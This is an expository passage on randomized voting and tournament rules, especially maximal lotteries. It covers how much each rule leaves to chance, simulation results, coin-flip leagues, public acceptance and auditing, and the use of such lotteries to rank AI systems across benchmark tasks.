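Jia and Peng (2026), in *Robust Lottery Compression for Metric Voting*, found that 164 places on the list are enough to get below 3. Seddighin and Seddighin (2026), in *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates*, need only two candidates, though the odds may be unequal. The improvement they prove for every election is far too small to matter in practice, but their method guarantees 7/3 if one candidate is the first choice of half the voters. No rule that draws between only two candidates can guarantee less than 7/3 in every election.

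### When the better team loses

Both measures treat the results as an accurate record of how good the teams are. Metric distortion, for example, assumes that every ballot ranks the candidates correctly by distance. If results are partly luck, the team with the most wins may not be the best.

Suppose one team in a group of four wins each match with probability 60%, while the other three are evenly matched. Under the Bracket, the best team has to win two matches to take the title, so its chance is 36%. Counting wins and drawing lots between the leaders also gives it exactly 36%. The maximal lottery gives it 34.8%, because it sometimes gives a chance to a team with one win at the expense of teams with two. Drawing a name from a hat would give it 25%.

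Even an undefeated team is the best team only about 42% of the time here, because the best team goes undefeated with probability 21.6% and one of the other three does so with probability 30%. Having each pair play more matches can raise this figure, but switching to another Condorcet-consistent rule can't, since all such rules choose the undefeated team.

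## How much is left to luck, and is that acceptable?

Luck already affects the matches, and if nobody is undefeated, the draw adds more. To measure how much, imagine that the organisers hold the draw twice with the same match results. The two draws crown different teams with probability $1-\sum_x p_x^2$, which is 0 if one team is certain of the title. In the running example, the rules compare as follows:

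| Rule | Teams with a chance | Chance that a second draw changes the champion |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized Single Elimination Bracket | 2 | 44% |
| King of the Hill, random-order Banks draw | 3 | 63% |
| Randomized Death Match | 4 | 64% |
| Maximal lottery | 3 | 67% |
| Iterative Condorcet Rule | 4 | 68% |
| Randomized Voting Caterpillar | 4 | 69% |
| Winner-stays-on Markov chain | 4 | 70% |
| Top Cycle Rule | 4 | 75% |

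The number of teams with a chance of winning can be misleading. Death Match gives all four teams a chance, but its champion is easier to predict than the maximal lottery's because team a wins half the time. In the eight-team tournament with a star and its nemesis, the figure falls to 41% for the Banks draw but stays at 67% for the maximal lottery.

### Simulated elections

To see how often maximal lotteries leave the result to chance, Brandl and colleagues simulated elections with 5, 11 or 21 candidates and 5, 51 or 501 voters. They generated 100,000 elections for each combination, using a model called *impartial anonymous culture*. It treats every possible tally, meaning every list of how many voters submit each ranking, as equally likely. With 501 voters, the results were:

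| Candidates | One certain winner | Three with a chance: win-loss / margin version | Five or more with a chance: win-loss / margin version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75% | 24% / 25% | under 1% / under 1% |
| 11 | 48% | 40% / 44% | 12% / 8% |
| 21 | 31% | 38% / 48% | 31% / 21% |

With 21 candidates, an average of 3.18 had a chance of winning under the win-loss version and 2.87 under the margin version. Real elections should need the draw less often, since models of this kind are known to produce fewer Condorcet winners than occur in practice. Brandl and colleagues cite a similar result from Brandt and Seedig, who generated rankings in several ways and found that, with up to 30 candidates, fewer than four had a chance on average. A random ballot, by contrast, gives nearly every candidate some chance in nearly every election.

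The margin version is also less random when both versions draw from the same candidates. The simulations measured randomness by *Shannon entropy*, scaled so that 0 means the winner is certain and 1 means every candidate has an equal chance. In the earlier election where 97 of 100 voters prefer a to b, the entropy is 1 under the win-loss version and 0.24 under the margin version. On average, the gap widened with more candidates or voters.

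But the margin version gives voters more opportunities to gain by casting false ballots. In a separate experiment with three to six candidates, Brandl and colleagues generated 2,000 elections for each setting and tried every ballot that a voter could cast instead of an honest one. They counted a manipulation only if it helped the voter regardless of how strongly she preferred some candidates to others. As the number of voters grew, the share of elections in which someone could manipulate the margin version soon approached the share without a Condorcet winner, about a quarter for five candidates. The share that someone could manipulate under the win-loss version was much lower and kept falling, because one voter in a large electorate can rarely reverse a majority.

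### Evenly matched leagues

A maximal lottery leaves far more to chance in a league of evenly matched teams than in the simulated elections. If every match among 21 teams is a coin flip, 10.5 teams on average have some chance of being chosen as the winner. In the simulated elections, about three of 21 candidates do, because the voters' rankings make the majority results more orderly.

Fisher and Reeves found the exact distribution in 1995. Scott and Fey (2010), in *The Minimal Covering Set in Large Tournaments*, give their formula for the chance that exactly k of n teams can win:

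$$P(k\text{ teams have a chance})=\binom{n}{k}\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}\quad\text{for odd }k,$$

and 0 for even k. With five teams, the lottery names one certain winner 31% of the time, draws among three teams 63% of the time and among all five 6% of the time. With twenty teams, between 7 and 13 have a chance in 94% of leagues. As n grows, the share of teams with a chance settles ever closer to one half.

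Brandl's proof explains the formula. For any group of k teams, where k is odd, the argument for uniqueness shows that the group's win-loss matrix sends exactly one line of vectors to zero, and that the nonzero vectors on this line have no entry equal to 0. The group can share the lottery only if all the entries of such a vector have the same sign. Reversing every match between some members of the group and the rest of the group changes the sign of those members' entries. When matches are decided by coin flips, the reversed results are as likely as the original ones, so all $2^{k-1}$ patterns of signs are equally likely, counting a pattern and its opposite as one. The entries therefore all have the same sign with probability $1/2^{k-1}$.

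Each of the n − k teams outside the group must also lose to the lottery more often than it beats it. This has probability 1/2 for each outsider, since reversing all its matches against the group reverses the balance, and it can never be exactly level. Multiplying gives

$$\frac{1}{2^{k-1}}\cdot\frac{1}{2^{\,n-k}}=\frac{1}{2^{n-1}}$$

for every group of odd size, and there are $\binom nk$ groups with k teams. The same proof works for random margins, for example if they are independent and normally distributed around zero. Counting margins therefore doesn't shorten the list of possible champions when the teams are evenly matched, although it may make their chances less equal.

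The other rules narrow the field even less. Fey proved that in coin-flip tournaments the probability that the Banks set contains every team approaches 1 as the number of teams, n, grows. The top cycle and the uncovered set contain the Banks set, so the same is true of them. The proof uses the fact that a typical team x beats about half the others, and that the teams it beat include many separate cycle-free groups, each with roughly log₂ n members. Team x belongs to the Banks set if, for at least one of these groups, no team that beat x also beat the whole group. For any single group, the probability of this stays above some fixed positive number for every n. Since the number of groups grows with n, the chance that all of them fail shrinks so fast that in a large league this is unlikely to happen to even one team.

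For the top cycle, ten teams are already enough to make this likely:

| Teams | Chance that the top cycle contains everyone | Average number with a chance under a maximal lottery |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 38% | 2 |
| 6 | 68% | 3 |
| 8 | 88% | 4 |
| 10 | 96% | 5 |
| 20 | 99.99% | 10 |

Fey's theorem is about which teams have any chance of winning, however small, so it doesn't prove that their chances are nearly equal. Under the winner-stays-on chain, though, the chances often are nearly equal. In a large league where every match is a coin flip, a team's chance of the title is roughly its wins divided by its defeats, divided again by the number of teams. A team with 60 wins and 39 defeats in a league of 100 would take the title about 1.5% of the time, not much more than the 1% it would get in an equal draw. This is less worrying in a coin-flip league, because no team is better than another and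 so the draw can't miss the best one.

Small leagues are less extreme. Kruger and Airiau examined six-team tournaments whose top cycle contains every team, counting tournaments that differ only in the teams' names as one. The Banks set had three members in 14 of them, four in 8, five in 9 and six in 3. That makes 34 tournaments, but there should be 35, because six teams can produce 56 different tournaments and in 21 of those some smaller group beats everyone outside it. Their list therefore seems to be missing one, which hardly changes the distribution. In all 35, a maximal lottery would draw among three or five teams.

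Kruger and Airiau also tried giving the title to whichever team is most likely to win the Banks draw. This picked a single team in 31 of the 34 tournaments and left one two-way tie and two three-way ties. Their text gives 32 single winners, but their full table has 31, which also fits the total. This rule can therefore remove most of the luck from small leagues, but it lets a match between two clones affect other teams' claims to the title.

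### Would people accept it?

Brandl and colleagues accept that choosing the US president by lottery would be highly controversial, and that many people would see it as a failure of democracy. One reply is that the lottery would almost never be needed, since nearly all large public elections have a Condorcet winner. Choosing officials by lot also has a long history in democracies, and people in ancient Athens saw it as a main feature of democracy.

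Rivest and Shen point to more recent ties settled by chance. In 2009, two tied candidates for a council seat in Cave Creek, Arizona, drew cards from a shuffled deck, and a coin toss decided who became mayor of Wendell, Idaho. In 2010, officials in Sealy, Texas, rolled dice to settle a tied council election. These precedents are only partly relevant to cycles, because everyone can see that two candidates with the same number of votes are tied, but supporters of a candidate with the most first choices may not agree that a cycle is a tie.

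The political scientist William Riker and Roger Myerson raise a more principled objection, that an outcome that depends partly on chance isn't purely an expression of what the voters want. Rivest and Shen reply that the objection is backwards, because in their contest between voting systems only a rule that uses chance can avoid losing to some rival.

Their own simulations suggest that this advantage of chance is small in practice. They compared the margin version with the Schulze method, which compares candidates through chains of pairwise victories and uses chance only as a last resort. In 10,000 simulated elections with 100 voters each, the Schulze winner was among the lottery's possible winners 99.5% of the time. The lottery's net advantage over the Schulze method was 76 votes in total, or less than a hundredth of a vote per election. Always electing the lottery's most likely candidate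 did better against the Schulze method, with a net advantage of 1,402 votes. Someone who wants popular winners on average therefore has little reason to insist on a random choice. The case for chance rests more on treating tied candidates equally and on guarantees that hold for every possible set of ballots.

#### When there is only one draw

A voter may like a lottery's average result and still prefer a safe compromise if the draw takes place only once. Luck matters less when the draw is repeated. If the coworkers who draw lots for lunch choose among three equally likely restaurants, the average is 80 visits to each in 240 working days, with a typical deviation of about seven. Sport offers far fewer repetitions. If the same three teams end each season in a cycle, a given team has about a 30% chance of winning none of three titles. Squads also change, so a lucky draw does little to compensate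 players who lost one several years earlier.

Brandl and colleagues suggest internet radio as another suitable use, with a lottery picking each song based on the listeners' stored preferences. Listeners don't have to vote again before each song, and they can change their rankings whenever they like. Each draw is independent of the previous ones, so past draws never lower a song's chances, though the same song may play twice in a row.

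Dividing the prize avoids the draw, and it works for prize money, a budget or time on a shared facility. A trophy or a place in the next round can't be divided, but dividing any prize money that comes with it can reduce what is at stake in the draw.

#### Checking the odds and the draw

Rivest and Shen list three practical drawbacks of the margin version: its basis in game theory may confuse voters and officials, it may need dice, and nobody has a clear method for auditing it efficiently. They add that many other rules based on rankings are also hard to audit.

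The first two are easier to handle in a league. The match results are public, so anyone can check the odds of a maximal lottery by adding up the columns, even if finding them took a computer. For chances of 1/3, 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/9, the organisers can put nine balls in a drum and give three each to the first two teams and one to each of the others. For a group of four, they can roll a die once, with two faces for each of the three teams in the cycle.

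An election audit is harder because the reported result is a list of probabilities. Under the margin version, even a small counting error can change the odds without changing who beat whom. But the count is simple to report, because polling stations need to send only the totals for each pair of candidates, and ten candidates make 45 pairs. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the candidate with the fewest first choices, needs much more information from the ballots.

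#### A champion with fewer wins

If every match in a group of four is a coin flip, then in one group out of eight a maximal lottery gives the title to a team with fewer wins than a rival. In the running example, this happens when the draw picks c, and supporters of a and b would have reason to complain.

The usual replies are that c beat a, and that one match is weak evidence of which team is better. In the earlier group with one stronger team, using the maximal lottery instead of counting wins lowered that team's chance of winning by only about one percentage point. The replies are less convincing when a nemesis with one win has the same chance as a star with six. But the problem there is the maximal lottery's odds more than chance itself, since the Bracket also uses a random draw and gives c and the nemesis no chance.

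### Recommendations and actual use

Felsenthal and Machover discussed whether the lottery suits real political elections. Rivest and Shen recommended the margin version for such elections, but conceded that election authorities might reasonably prefer the Schulze method because it is monotone. Hoang (2017) emphatically recommends the win-loss version in *Strategy-Proofness of the Randomized Condorcet Voting System*, mainly because it gives no voter a reason to lie when there is a Condorcet winner.

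Groups can already use both versions online. Brandl and colleagues mention a French-language voting site that offers the win-loss version and a tool called Pnyx, hosted by the Technical University of Munich, that offers the margin version.

The lottery can also rank competitors without anyone drawing lots. Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory*, compare AI systems by treating each system as a candidate and each task as a voter that ranks them. This avoids adding up scores from tasks with different scales. They favour the margin version partly because near-copies of a system don't distort that version's results. Near-copies can distort Elo ratings, which come from chess. In one of their examples, A beats C 90% of the time, but after ten copies of a third player, B, are added, the Elo ratings give A only a 63% chance of beating C.

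One method for producing a full ranking computes a maximal lottery, records the systems with a positive chance of winning, removes them and repeats the process with the rest. When it was applied to 25 language models tested on eight tasks, including web shopping and database use, each of the first six rounds had a single certain winner, beginning with GPT-4. In the seventh, two models had probabilities of 56% and 43%. These probabilities became part of the models' scores, so the ranking did not depend on a random draw.

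The method is harder to use with very large fields. For a set of online games of Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game, the payoff table would have needed a row and a column for each of 52,958 players, or about 2.8 billion entries. Lanctot and colleagues tested simpler rules on these games, and of those, counting pairwise wins best predicted how the players would rank in further games.
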